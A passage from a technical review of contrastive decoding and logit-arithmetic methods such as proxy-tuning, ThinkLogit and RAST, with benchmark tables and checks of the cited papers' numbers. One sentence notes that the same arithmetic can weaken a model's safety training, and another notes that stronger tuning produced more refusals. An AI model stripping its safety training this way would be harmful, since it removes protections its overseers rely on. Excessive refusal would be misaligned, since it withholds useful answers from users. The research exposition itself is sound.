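| PIQA | 82.6 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| SIQA | 52.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| WinoGrande | 77.3 | 77.8 | 76.5 |
| MMLU | 63.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| Average | 72.4 | 73.5 | 73.1 |

The averages in the last row differ from the paper's, which are 72.4 for the plain model and 74.9 and 74.5 for the two contrastive settings. The paper's plain-model average includes MMLU, the third-lowest score, but its contrastive averages leave it out. Over the same eight tests, the gain at β = 0.5 is 1.1 points, less than half the gain in the paper's averages. Most of it comes from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday event, and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions. The other six tests rose by an average of 0.3 points.

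Contrastive decoding often lowered scores when the models had to write out their reasoning about everyday matters. On CommonsenseQA, the three smaller experts lost 1.9 to 3.6 points and the largest lost 0.4. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, the 65B expert's score rose from 69.5 to 71.5, while the 7B and 30B experts' scores fell by about a point.

Factual recall also got worse. TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, fell from 72.2 to 69.9, and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, fell from 60.0 to 57.8. These are losses of 2.3 and 2.2 points, though the paper prints 2.1 and 2.4. Because TriviaQA's answer key is incomplete, O'Brien and Lewis checked by hand 100 answers from each method that had been marked wrong. They judged 49 of the plain model's answers and 46 of the contrastive ones to be correct. Adjusting for this raises the TriviaQA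 scores to 85.8 and 83.7, but the loss is almost the same.

### How the written reasoning changes

O'Brien and Lewis sorted the errors on 100 randomly chosen GSM8K problems by their main cause to see how contrastive decoding affects solutions.

| Main cause of the wrong answer | Greedy decoding | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 4 | 8 |
| Missing step | 22 | 20 |
| Misunderstanding of the problem | 24 | 21 |
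| Runaway repetition | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 54 | 52 |

They conclude that the contrast makes arithmetic worse and logical reasoning better, but the sample is too small to establish that. No category changed by more than four problems, and the totals differ by only two, although the contrast gained about six points on the full benchmark. The sample evidently missed most of the improvement, so it can't show where it came from.

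A separate test adds a little support for the claim about arithmetic. When the models completed bare multiplications and subtractions with numbers of up to four digits, contrastive decoding lowered accuracy at all four expert sizes, though by less than a percentage point each time. The 65B expert's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.6%.

The most informative comparison used 26,000 sampled solutions from each method. With the contrast, 51.1% were correct, against 44.6% without it. Both sets of solutions were about 216 characters long and followed the format of the examples equally often, so neither length nor format explains the gain. But the solutions produced with the contrast copied fewer words from the question. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that this may be linked to the gain, since copying the question doesn't help solve it, and the subtraction penalises copying if small models do it more than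 large ones.

Subtracting a small model probably matters at only a minority of tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, compared pairs of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MMLU. At each position, they measured the gap between the two models' log-probabilities for the token with the highest contrastive score. The gap was below 0.25 at 64.4% of positions, below 1 at 81.1%, and 8 or more at 3.1%. At β = 0.5, a gap of 0.25 changes a token's probability by only about 13% relative to a token on which the models agree. This measure misses cases in which the subtraction lowers a rival token's score but leaves the top token's score unchanged. Also, one of the three pairs contrasted a tuned model with its untuned version, not a large model with a small one.

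### Weakness matters more than size

O'Brien and Lewis also replaced the 1.5B amateur with checkpoints from different stages of a 7B model's training. The 65B expert solved 51.0% of GSM8K problems without an amateur.

| Amateur | Training text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Full amount | 56.8 |
| 7B | 130 billion tokens | 57.0 |
| 7B | 300 billion tokens | 56.8 |
| 7B | 1.3 trillion tokens | 49.9 |

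The three 7B amateurs are equally large, but only the fully trained one did harm. Stopping the training at a tenth of the way made the same model as useful as the much smaller one. O'Brien and Lewis take this to mean that the contrast highlights whatever a model learns late in training. (A badly prompted copy of the expert can serve as an amateur too, though it worked less well.)

So a good amateur for reasoning has to be clearly worse than the expert, which matches the results on open-ended text. This doesn't explain why subtracting the amateur's predictions should make answers more accurate, since the amateur can't add any information that the expert lacks.

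### Extrapolating to an imaginary larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*. The large model (the expert) and the small one (the amateur) usually belong to the same family and share training data. If a token's logit is higher in the large model than in the small one, it would presumably be even higher in a still larger model. Adding the difference between the two logits to the large model's logit extrapolates that trend.

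The argument needs one strong assumption, which is that every token's logit follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Write S for the number of parameters, and let a and b be two constants that differ from token to token:

L(S) = a + b × log S

The softer score can be rearranged into the expert's logit plus β times the contrast term:

(1 + β) × L(expert) − β × L(amateur) = L(expert) + β × [L(expert) − L(amateur)]

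On a straight line, the contrast term equals b × (log S_expert − log S_amateur). Substituting this gives:

score = a + b × [log S_expert + β × (log S_expert − log S_amateur)]

This has the same form as the first equation, with the square bracket in place of log S. The score is therefore the logit of a model whose log size equals the bracket. Undoing the logarithm gives that model's size:

S_imaginary = S_expert × (S_expert / S_amateur)^β

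If the distance from the amateur to the expert is one step along the line, the method goes a fraction β of a step beyond the expert. The imaginary size is the same for every token, so if the assumption held exactly, the softmax of these scores would reproduce the larger model's predictions.

Chang and colleagues state the theorem for the original score, in which an amateur temperature τ sets the strength of the contrast. They rewrite that score as follows:

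L(expert) − L(amateur) / τ = (1 − 1/τ) × { L(expert) + [L(expert) − L(amateur)] / (τ − 1) }

The expression in curly brackets is the softer score with β = 1 / (τ − 1). The factor in front of it multiplies all logits equally, so if τ > 1, it acts like a change of temperature and preserves their order.

Neither paper gives the imaginary sizes for the LLaMA experiments, but we can calculate them by combining the two papers. The 65B expert is about 43 times as large as the 1.5B amateur.

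| β | Imaginary model | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65B (the expert itself) | 51.0 |
| 0.25 | About 170B | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | About 430B | 56.8 |
| 1 | About 2,800B | 44.6 |

The scores match the theory's predictions up to a point. But a real model with 2,800 billion parameters and comparable training is unlikely to do worse than one with 65 billion, so the lines must bend somewhere. The further the method extrapolates, the more a bend distorts the result. Chang and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why different tasks need different contrast strengths. When the straight-line assumption fits a task badly, a weaker contrast keeps the imaginary model closer to the expert.

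The result with the fully trained 7B amateur is harder to explain. At β = 0.5, subtracting it would correspond to using an imaginary model of about 200 billion parameters, which should have beaten the expert, but it scored below the expert. Chang and colleagues prefer a much smaller amateur because a line can be extended more reliably from two points that are far apart, and because a very small model is less likely to know the easy answers, so subtracting it is less likely to penalise them. The theorem contains neither reason, and it doesn't cover a partly trained amateur, whose weakness is unrelated to its size.

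The theorem also doesn't cover the original experiments on open-ended text, because it requires an amateur temperature above 1, and Li and colleagues used 1 for OPT and 0.5 for GPT-2. At τ = 1, the expert gets no weight beyond its part in the contrast term. Under the straight-line assumption, the score then ranks tokens only by how fast their logits rise with model size, regardless of how low they start. At τ = 0.5, the score equals the negative of the logits of a hypothetical model even smaller than the amateur. For the GPT-2 pair, that model would have fewer than 10 million parameters, and the method would choose the plausible token with the lowest logit under it. The experiments also withheld most of the prompt from the amateur, so the two models differed in more than size.

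### When both models know the answer

If the subtraction extends a straight line, it should go wrong where the true curve flattens out. Chang and colleagues call this error "obvious blindness" and illustrate it with a question about flying animals whose clues point to bees. Both models give "bees" a high probability, but only the expert gives some probability to "invertebrates", a less usual and less accurate answer, since many invertebrates can't fly. Because that probability is much higher in the expert than in the small model, the contrast raises it further, and "invertebrates" overtakes "bees".

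Invented numbers show how little it takes. Suppose both models give "bees" a probability of 0.6, while "invertebrates" has 0.02 under the amateur and 0.2 under the expert. At β = 0.5:

- "bees": 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.6)^0.5 = 0.60
- "invertebrates": 0.2 × (0.2 / 0.02)^0.5 = 0.63

The plausibility mask does not prevent this. It kept the second half of "unicorn" because the expert gave that token a probability close to 1, so the mask removed every other token. Here the cut-off at α = 0.1 is 0.06, and the expert's probability for "invertebrates" is well above it.

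Chang and colleagues found the same effect in the phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden". Even small models in the Pythia family, which were all trained on identical data, predict each next word of the phrase well. Contrasting with τ = 1 reduced the probabilities of the correct words to nearly zero. With τ = 2, which is the same as β = 1, the probabilities were still far from the Pythia models' own predictions.

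This may also be why recall suffered in the LLaMA tests. A quiz question often has a well-known answer that the small model has learned too, so the subtraction favors a less familiar alternative. The same could happen with an easy sum in the middle of a solution, where both models predict the next digit correctly. Nobody has checked this explanation against the individual errors, and the losses were small.

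### Fitting a curve instead of a line

At least three models are needed to see whether a token's probability levels off as models get larger. If a medium-sized model in the example above gave "invertebrates" a probability of 0.19, the probability would have levelled off before the expert's size, and a much larger model would probably also give it about 0.2. Chang and colleagues used this idea to develop asymptotic probability decoding, which estimates the probability that a token would have in an infinitely large model.

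They assume that a falling probability levels off exponentially. With s as the logarithm of model size:

p(s) = p_∞ + a × exp(−b × (s − d))

Here p_∞ is the final level and d is the size at which the fall begins. For a rising probability, they fit the curve to 1 − p instead. Running a whole family of models and fitting a curve for every token would make generation very slow, so they do that work in advance and store the result in a retrained amateur:

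1. All the models in the family process a collection of text, and the system records their probabilities for the expert's 20 likeliest tokens and a few less likely ones.
2. The system subtracts the current amateur from the expert and treats the resulting probability as a guess at p_∞.
3. A small neural network looks at the guess and the recorded probabilities, and chooses a, b and d.
4. If the resulting curve fits the recorded probabilities badly, training adjusts the amateur to improve the next guess.

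A further penalty keeps the amateur's logits near their original values. Without it, training tends to push all those logits to zero, and the method then simply returns the expert's own predictions. After training, the new amateur replaces the old one, and generation takes no more compute than ordinary contrastive decoding. Chang and colleagues needed only a million lines of Wikipedia, or 1.6% of it, for this training.

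The first experiment measured factual accuracy in open-ended text, using 16,000 prompts from the FactualityPrompts benchmark, which counts how many of the names in a continuation are missing from the relevant Wikipedia pages. The experts were Pythia 6.9B and OPT-6.7B, and each method restricted its distribution in the same way before sampling (p = 0.8, at most 20 candidate tokens).

| Expert and method | Names missing from Wikipedia pages | Distinct-2 | Severely repetitive texts |
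|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, contrastive decoding | 42.2% | 0.49 | 0.4% |
| Pythia, asymptotic decoding | 41.1% | 0.47 | 1.5% |
| OPT, contrastive decoding | 38.2% | 0.44 | 0.8% |
| OPT, asymptotic decoding | 34.1% | 0.46 | 3.4% |

The repair made the text somewhat more factual at similar diversity, but it also brought back some of the repetition that contrastive decoding was designed to remove. This is unsurprising, since a repeated word is often another obvious choice to which both models give high probability.

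Human raters noticed little difference between asymptotic and contrastive decoding. On 150 Pythia continuations, the average ratings for factual accuracy were 2.07 out of 5 with asymptotic decoding and 2.00 with contrastive, and the overall ratings were identical at 2.58. The accuracy gap was wider, at 2.31 to 2.16, with a sampling method that adjusts its own cut-off. Differences of this size are uncertain because the two raters of each text agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.39 for accuracy.

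Question answering tests the theory more directly. The table gives the perplexity of the correct answers, so a lower number means the method assigned them higher probability. It includes Pythia 12B, a larger real model, for comparison.

| Test | Pythia 6.9B | Contrastive | Asymptotic | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |
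| QASC, question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |
| QASC, question and facts | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| ARC | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| SocialIQA | 8.44 | 7.60 | 7.38 | 7.90 |

The two QASC rows are the most informative. They use the same questions, but in the second version the prompt also states the facts needed to answer them, which makes the answers more obvious. The results match what "obvious blindness" predicts. Ordinary contrastive decoding improved on the plain model in the hard version, without the facts, but gave almost no improvement in the easy one. Asymptotic decoding did about as well as ordinary contrastive decoding on the hard version and much better on the easy one.

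The evidence is weaker for other model families. With OPT, contrastive decoding answered 70.7% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, against 69.5% for asymptotic decoding. OPT-13B gave the correct answers lower probability than OPT-6.7B did on most of these tests, so extrapolating from smaller OPT models to larger ones is unreliable. With Qwen1.5, the smallest available amateur had 0.5 billion parameters and the expert only 4 billion. Contrastive decoding slightly lowered the probability of the correct answers on all six tests, while asymptotic decoding raised it on four.

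All these results also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Chang and colleagues picked the best contrast strength for each test after seeing the scores and left out questions whose correct answer was not among the expert's 20 most likely tokens.

### Speakers, listeners and shared errors

Li and colleagues compare contrastive decoding to an informed speaker addressing a less informed listener. If the listener could have guessed "bees", the speaker has some reason to say something else. Choosing another word in the bees example is then a success on this account, though it is an error on the extrapolation account.

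Whether a continuation should be penalized for being predictable depends on the task. A continuation that anyone could predict wastes the reader's time in a story or an encyclopedia article, but the predictable answer to a quiz question is usually the correct one. The speaker account therefore fits contrastive decoding's success in open-ended writing and its losses in recall. It also fits the reduced copying in maths solutions, since repeating the question tells the listener nothing.

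The speaker account is less helpful in explaining why contrast should make a solution more correct, since an informative solution can still be wrong. It also gives no reason to choose one contrast strength over another. The extrapolation account does better on both points, but only for the softer score, and only the speaker account applies to the original settings.

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, propose a third explanation, which starts from the models' errors. They treat each model's logit as the logit of an ideal model plus an error. In the softer score, the ideal part stays as it is and the errors combine:

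remaining error = (1 + β) × expert error − β × amateur error

Suppose the amateur makes the same errors as the expert, but k times as large. The remaining error is then (1 − β × (k − 1)) times the expert's. If k is 3, a β of 0.5 cancels the error completely, while a β of 1 overshoots and leaves an error as large as the original, with the opposite sign. If the two models' errors are unrelated, they don't cancel. The method amplifies the expert's errors and adds the amateur's, so the typical error more than doubles when k is 3 and β is 0.5.

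Real pairs lie between these extremes. For k = 3 and β = 0.5, the formula implies that subtraction helps only if the correlation between the errors is above about 0.78. This demanding condition helps explain why researchers choose both models from one family. The formula also explains why subtracting the fully trained 7B LLaMA does harm. An amateur almost as good as the expert has few enlarged errors to cancel, but it still adds errors of its own. The argument doesn't depend on size, so it applies equally to a partly trained amateur. Its weakness is that k and the correlation can't be measured directly, because nobody knows the ideal logits.

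Tao and colleagues found only a small benefit when they tested contrastive decoding on models fine-tuned on limited data. It raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-7B-Chat and Qwen2-1.5B on law and logic questions by 0.5 to 1.2 points. On a Chinese version of GSM8K, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is only two or three of the 659 problems. LLaMA, by contrast, had gained several points on word problems.

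### Which skills new models learn from contrastive text

If the contrast favours what a stronger model has learned and a weaker one hasn't, training other models on the generated text might help them learn it too. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* reports scores for new models trained on a mixture containing 30% generated text, with each score averaged over ten models. The best amateur was a copy of the expert saved after 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

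| Test | Original text only | With ordinary samples | With contrastive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity tracking | 27.8 | 28.1 | 30.4 |
| EWoK (knowledge of the world) | 53.2 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| WUG (forming new words) | 66.9 | 64.7 | 70.6 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 71.0 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 24.5 | 23.6 | 23.7 |

Contrastive text led ordinary samples by 2.2 points on entity tracking, the task of following objects through a text. Its largest lead was on WUG, which tests how models turn adjectives into nouns. That is a language skill, so the benefit is not confined to reasoning. Ordinary samples did slightly better on grammar and on predicting unseen text. The mask alone did not produce the gains.

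Part of the advantage may come from selection, because the experiment compared many amateurs and reported the most successful one as the main result. Over seven tests, not counting perplexity, that amateur improved scores by an average of 4.9%, compared with 3.0% for ordinary samples. The best of the smaller amateurs achieved 3.7%, and one amateur, made by randomly switching off a tenth of the attention connections in the generating model, lowered the average by 1.4%. Ordinary sampling restricted to the 200 most likely tokens also achieved 3.7%, matching the best smaller amateur.

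Grammar scores peaked at 72.5 when contrastive text made up a fifth of the mixture and dropped to 66.5 when it made up nine tenths. Entity tracking stayed above 30 in most of these mixtures. This fits the idea that the subtraction plays down simple patterns, including grammar. However, too much generated text of any kind might damage grammar, and the experiment did not test this by varying the share of ordinary samples in the same way.

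Later work makes more use of the contrast in training. *LightReasoner* (2025) uses the differences between expert and amateur as a training signal for reasoning, so only one model has to run afterwards. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) describes how to generate instruction-following examples with a fully trained chat model as the expert and the same model from before that training as the amateur.

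## What can the difference between a tuned and an untuned model be used for?

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing language model behaves, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions. Subtracting the untuned model's logits from the tuned model's shows how fine-tuning changed its predictions. Researchers add this difference to a larger model's logits to imitate the effect of fine-tuning that model, or exaggerate the difference to bring out rare side effects of the tuning.

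### Transferring the tuning to a larger model

Fine-tuning a very large model is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it at all if the developer keeps the weights private. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, therefore tuned a small model and transferred the result. Their method, proxy-tuning, gives each token v the score:

score(v) = large untuned logit(v) + small tuned logit(v) − small untuned logit(v)

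This is the *DExperts* formula with β = 1. The large model is the base, the small tuned model is the expert, and the small untuned model is the anti-expert. The method needs the large model's logits but not its weights.

There are two ways to group the terms:

- Large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned). The large model receives the small model's tuning.
- Small tuned + (large untuned − small untuned). The small tuned model receives the benefit of larger-scale pretraining, the initial training on general text. The bracket is the same large-versus-small contrast that Li and colleagues used for open-ended writing.

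Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same formula in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* and called it emulated fine-tuning. They illustrated it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Large untuned | Small tuned | Small untuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
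| "Boston" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| "1955" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

The large untuned model ranks the right city above the wrong one, but it gives slightly more probability to the year, which doesn't answer the question. The small tuned model ranks the wrong city first. Tuning doubled the small model's probability for each city and cut its probability for the year to less than a fifth of what it was. Applying the same ratios to the large model's probabilities puts "Paris" first.

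### The log ratio as a reward

Mitchell and colleagues derive the formula from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that raises a numerical reward. When developers fine-tune a chat model this way, they usually look for the model p that maximises:

average reward r(y) − k × KL(p|p_untuned)

Here y is a complete reply. The KL term measures how far the new model has moved from the untuned one, and k sets how heavily that movement counts. The solution multiplies each reply's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

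p_tuned(y) = p_untuned(y) × exp(r(y) / k) / Z

Solving for the reward, and ignoring the scaling constant Z, which is the same for every reply, gives:

r(y) = k × log [p_tuned(y) / p_untuned(y)]

Every fine-tuned model is therefore the best solution for some reward, even if its developers never used reinforcement learning. With k = 1, that reward is simply the log ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities. The final step keeps this reward but puts a larger model in the penalty term:

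p_new(y) = p_large(y) × [p_tuned(y) / p_untuned(y)] / Z

Written in logits, this is the proxy-tuning formula. If the reward stays the same and the penalty has weight k, the ratio is raised to the power 1/k, so the contrast strength β equals 1/k. A higher β therefore means a lighter penalty for departing from the large model's predictions.

The derivation has a gap, because it concerns whole replies, while the method rescales probabilities one token at a time to avoid summing over all possible replies, which would take far too long. The two procedures give the same result when the large model is the small untuned one, but not in general. The derivation also doesn't show that fine-tuning the large model directly would have taught it the same reward. Only experiments can show how similar the effects of tuning are at different model sizes.

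Mitchell and colleagues used the formula to study what each stage of training contributes. In the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, they combined large-scale pretraining with small-scale tuning, and small-scale pretraining with large-scale tuning. GPT-4 judged the replies to 256 conversational requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum. Adding small-scale tuning to a large untuned model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. Adding large-scale tuning to a small model mainly made replies more helpful. These results support the common view that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining.

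The accuracy measure is imperfect, since GPT-4 and human fact-checkers agreed only 61% of the time on whether a reply contained an error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Because the effect of tuning is a separate term, a user can also combine two kinds of tuning. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then weighted their log ratios by λ and 1 − λ. Changing λ moved the replies smoothly between helpfulness and harmlessness without further training. Using a 70B model as the base improved the trade-off.

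### Is a plausibility mask necessary?

Emulated fine-tuning uses the same kind of ratio that makes a mask necessary in contrastive decoding, so Mitchell and colleagues tested a filter. For tokens outside the small tuned model's nucleus, they set the ratio between the large and small untuned models' probabilities to 1, which stops the large model from promoting those tokens.

The filter made little difference. Without it, Llama 2's replies contained 0.300 factual errors per prompt. A filter at p = 0.95 lowered this to 0.289, but stricter filters at 0.9 and 0.8 raised it to about 0.35. Helpfulness stayed between 66.8 and 67.2 throughout. The filter probably matters little because the product includes the tuned model's probability as a third factor, which the original contrastive score lacks. The tuned model gives nonsensical tokens a very low probability, and this lowers their overall score.

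The combination also agrees with the small tuned model at most tokens. In a reply about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, for example, the large model mainly changed the numbers. Because of this agreement, the small tuned model can draft several tokens at a time for the other two models to check all at once, which made generation about 2.5 times as fast without changing the output.

### How much tuning transfers in Llama 2

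Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on Llama 2, using the difference between the untuned and chat versions of the 7B model to steer the untuned 70B model. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (instructions), win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K (word problems), % correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
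| ToxiGen, % toxic | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice, % correct | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended, % true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that, on average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and chat versions of the 70B model (the rounded scores above give 87%). The share was 53% on GSM8K, 97% on AlpacaFarm, and 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA, where the proxy-tuned model beat the chat model.

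The average is less impressive than it seems, because the 7B chat model alone closes 76% of the gap by the same calculation. The baseline is low because the untuned 70B model performs so badly without examples to show what kind of answer is wanted. When the prompt contains worked examples, the untuned 70B model solves 56.8% of GSM8K, more than either tuned version in the table. A fairer measure is how much the large model adds to the small chat model, which on GSM8K was 9 of the 29 points separating the two chat models.

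The questions in TruthfulQA invite popular misconceptions. The proxy-tuned model's open-ended answers were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model, and the two models' answers were almost equally informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage its knowledge, and that proxy-tuning avoids this. But the 7B chat model also scored higher than the 70B chat model on truth and informativeness combined, so part of the advantage may come from how the small model was tuned.

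The words that proxy-tuning promoted most on these questions suggest that it changed the model's style. They typically began phrases such as "There is no scientific" or appeared in "is a common myth". When Liu and colleagues raised β from 0.2 to 2.0, answers became steadily more truthful, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger tuning led to more refusals.

In the word problems, proxy-tuning affected the set-up of a calculation more than its result. It raised the chosen token's probability by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign and 0.056 to the right. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning mainly changes reasoning and style. Alternatively, the untuned model may already have been nearly certain of the result, which left less room for an increase.

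### Narrow skills, code and GPT-3.5

Proxy-tuning also worked with small models trained for a single task. A 7B model trained on GSM8K's practice problems solved 40.6% of the test. Adding the difference from its tuning to an untuned 70B model raised that model's score from 9.6% to 53.9%, compared with 67.9% for a 70B model trained directly. On the TriviaQA quiz questions, the proxy-tuned 70B model scored 62.7%, almost matching the 63.1% of the directly trained one. Over 99.7% of the proxy-tuned solutions to word problems put the answer after four hash signs, a convention that only the small tuned model had learned, so the difference can make a very unlikely token the most likely one.

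The results for programming were worse. Liu and colleagues' expert was Code Llama 7B Python, a version of Llama 2 with extensive extra training on code. The table shows how often at least one of ten attempts passed the tests.

| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code expert alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B code model, trained directly | 89.2 | 67.6 |

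The combination beat the small expert in only one of four comparisons, so the extra computation usually brought no improvement. In the second way of grouping the formula, the large model adds the benefit of more general pretraining to the code expert. Liu and colleagues think a model already specialised in code gains little from this, which may explain the result.

They also tried the method on GPT-3.5, a closed model whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. OpenAI's interface returned only the five highest log-probabilities, so they used multiple-choice questions about news after that date and adjusted only the probabilities of the four answer letters. The expert was a Llama 2 7B they had trained further on news articles.

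This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the expert scored only 37.2%. The same training had raised the small model's accuracy by 8.8 points, so about a quarter of that gain carried over to GPT-3.5. The test was favourable to the method, because Liu and colleagues had found the articles by searching for the test questions. An expert trained on ordinary recent news would probably help less.

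### Transferring long reasoning

Instruction tuning mostly changes how a reply begins and what tone it takes. Long reasoning is a harder test of transfer, because the model has to keep checking and correcting its work over thousands of tokens. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, using a method they call ThinkLogit. The base was Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning. The expert was a 1.5B model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and the anti-expert was the same model before that training. They set β to 1.

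| Test | 1.5B reasoning model | 32B untuned | ThinkLogit | 32B trained on R1 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

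The scores are average percentages over eight attempts. ThinkLogit beat both models it combined on every test, but on AIME 2025 it led the smaller model by only 0.4 points. AIME is a competition with 30 problems a year, so the rise from 14.6 to 22.5 is between two and three more correct answers. Across the six tests, ThinkLogit closed 30% of the gap to the fully trained 32B model.

The gain did not come from longer output alone. When Zhang and colleagues made a Qwen2.5-32B chat model continue by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, it often just repeated its conclusion. ThinkLogit produced words associated with backtracking and checking. On one problem about a polynomial, the small model answered 100 and the large one 55, while the combination made and corrected several mistakes before reaching the right answer, 15. On other problems, the combination failed because it kept a wrong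 assumption or reported a contradiction that wasn't there.

Zhang and colleagues trained the small model further on maths problems that only one of the two models had solved, teaching it to prefer the correct solution, whichever model had written it. Its score on the maths benchmark AIME 2025 rose to 21.7, but its score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench fell to 52.4, probably because the training included no programming.

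The small models also helped large models from other families. The largest gain was 25.9 points, for EXAONE-3.5-32B on a set of 500 maths problems. The difference can also improve a large model that already reasons at length. Zhang and colleagues used the difference between a 1.5B model before and after reinforcement learning to raise the fully trained 32B model's score from 45.8 to 47.5 on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025. ThinkLogit ran about 25% slower than the 32B model alone.

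### When transfer weakens

*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on how size affects transfer. It uses Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. The formula is the same as ThinkLogit's, but the sizes of both the small pair and the large model vary. Training the large model directly improves its scores, and the table shows how much of that gain the method recovered, averaged over six sets of maths problems. The figures for the 1.5B pair are calculated from the published scores.

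| Small pair | 7B base | 14B base | 32B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 37% | 27% |
| 7B | – | 84% | 63% |
| 14B | – | – | 85% |

The share falls along each row as the base grows, and rises down the last column as the small pair grows. The 27% for a 1.5B pair and a 32B base is close to ThinkLogit's 30% for the same sizes, although the training and most of the tests differed. Relative size doesn't fully explain the results, because the ratio of base to pair is about the same for the 1.5B pair with the 7B base, which recovered 45%, as for the 7B pair with the 32B base, which recovered 63%. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the prompts in their tests did not match those used to train the 1.5B model, which probably held it back.

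Averages also hide large differences between tests. With the 14B pair, the 32B model scored 80.7 on the MATH500 problem set, almost equal to the directly trained model's 81.3, but on AIME 2024 it scored 18.3 compared with the directly trained model's 27.6.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the good results to how little reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions. They had the untuned 32B model predict each next token in solutions written by its trained counterpart, and its top choice matched at 95% of positions. The mismatches were often at words that start a check or a new approach. If small and large models need similar changes at those few positions, the difference between a tuned and an untuned small model can provide them for a large one.

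The contrast terms of the small and large pairs are not identical, though, and transfer worked better when they pointed in more similar directions. This helps explain the results, but it isn't a practical way to predict whether transfer will work, because computing the large pair's contrast term requires the large tuned model that the method is meant to make unnecessary.

Transferring the difference from an 8B to a 70B Llama 3.1 model also worked, but unevenly. The 70B model's score rose from 56.1 to 82.2 on GSM8K, but only from 0 to 2.8 on AIME 2024. The 8B model's training had included GSM8K problems, which may partly explain the larger gain.

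### Training a difference that is easy to reuse

Proxy-tuning, ThinkLogit and RAST all run two small models alongside the large one. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, replace the pair with one model that outputs the difference directly. They start from the view that fine-tuning adds a reward to the untuned model's log-probabilities:

score(v) = log p_untuned(v) + r(v)

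Training changes only the reward model r and keeps the untuned model fixed. It uses the same examples and loss as ordinary fine-tuning. The reward model can then be added to a different base model. Training takes slightly longer, but generation needs one extra model instead of two.

Developers keep replacing their models, and they normally have to repeat the fine-tuning each time. Unlike the earlier researchers, Chijiwa and colleagues wanted to avoid this repetition. In one experiment, they trained the reward on the small Qwen2-0.5B and applied it to several sizes of its successor, Qwen2.5. Accuracy on GSM8K and on a test of instruction following was comparable to that of emulated fine-tuning.

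They also prove that if the new base's predictions are close to the old one's, and the reward for any one token is not too extreme, the two tuned models' predictions are close as well. This guarantee weakens as the bases' predictions diverge, so it is of little use when the new base is much more capable than the old one.

The same arithmetic can also weaken a model's safety training, as Zhang and colleagues note.

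### Exaggerating the difference to find side effects

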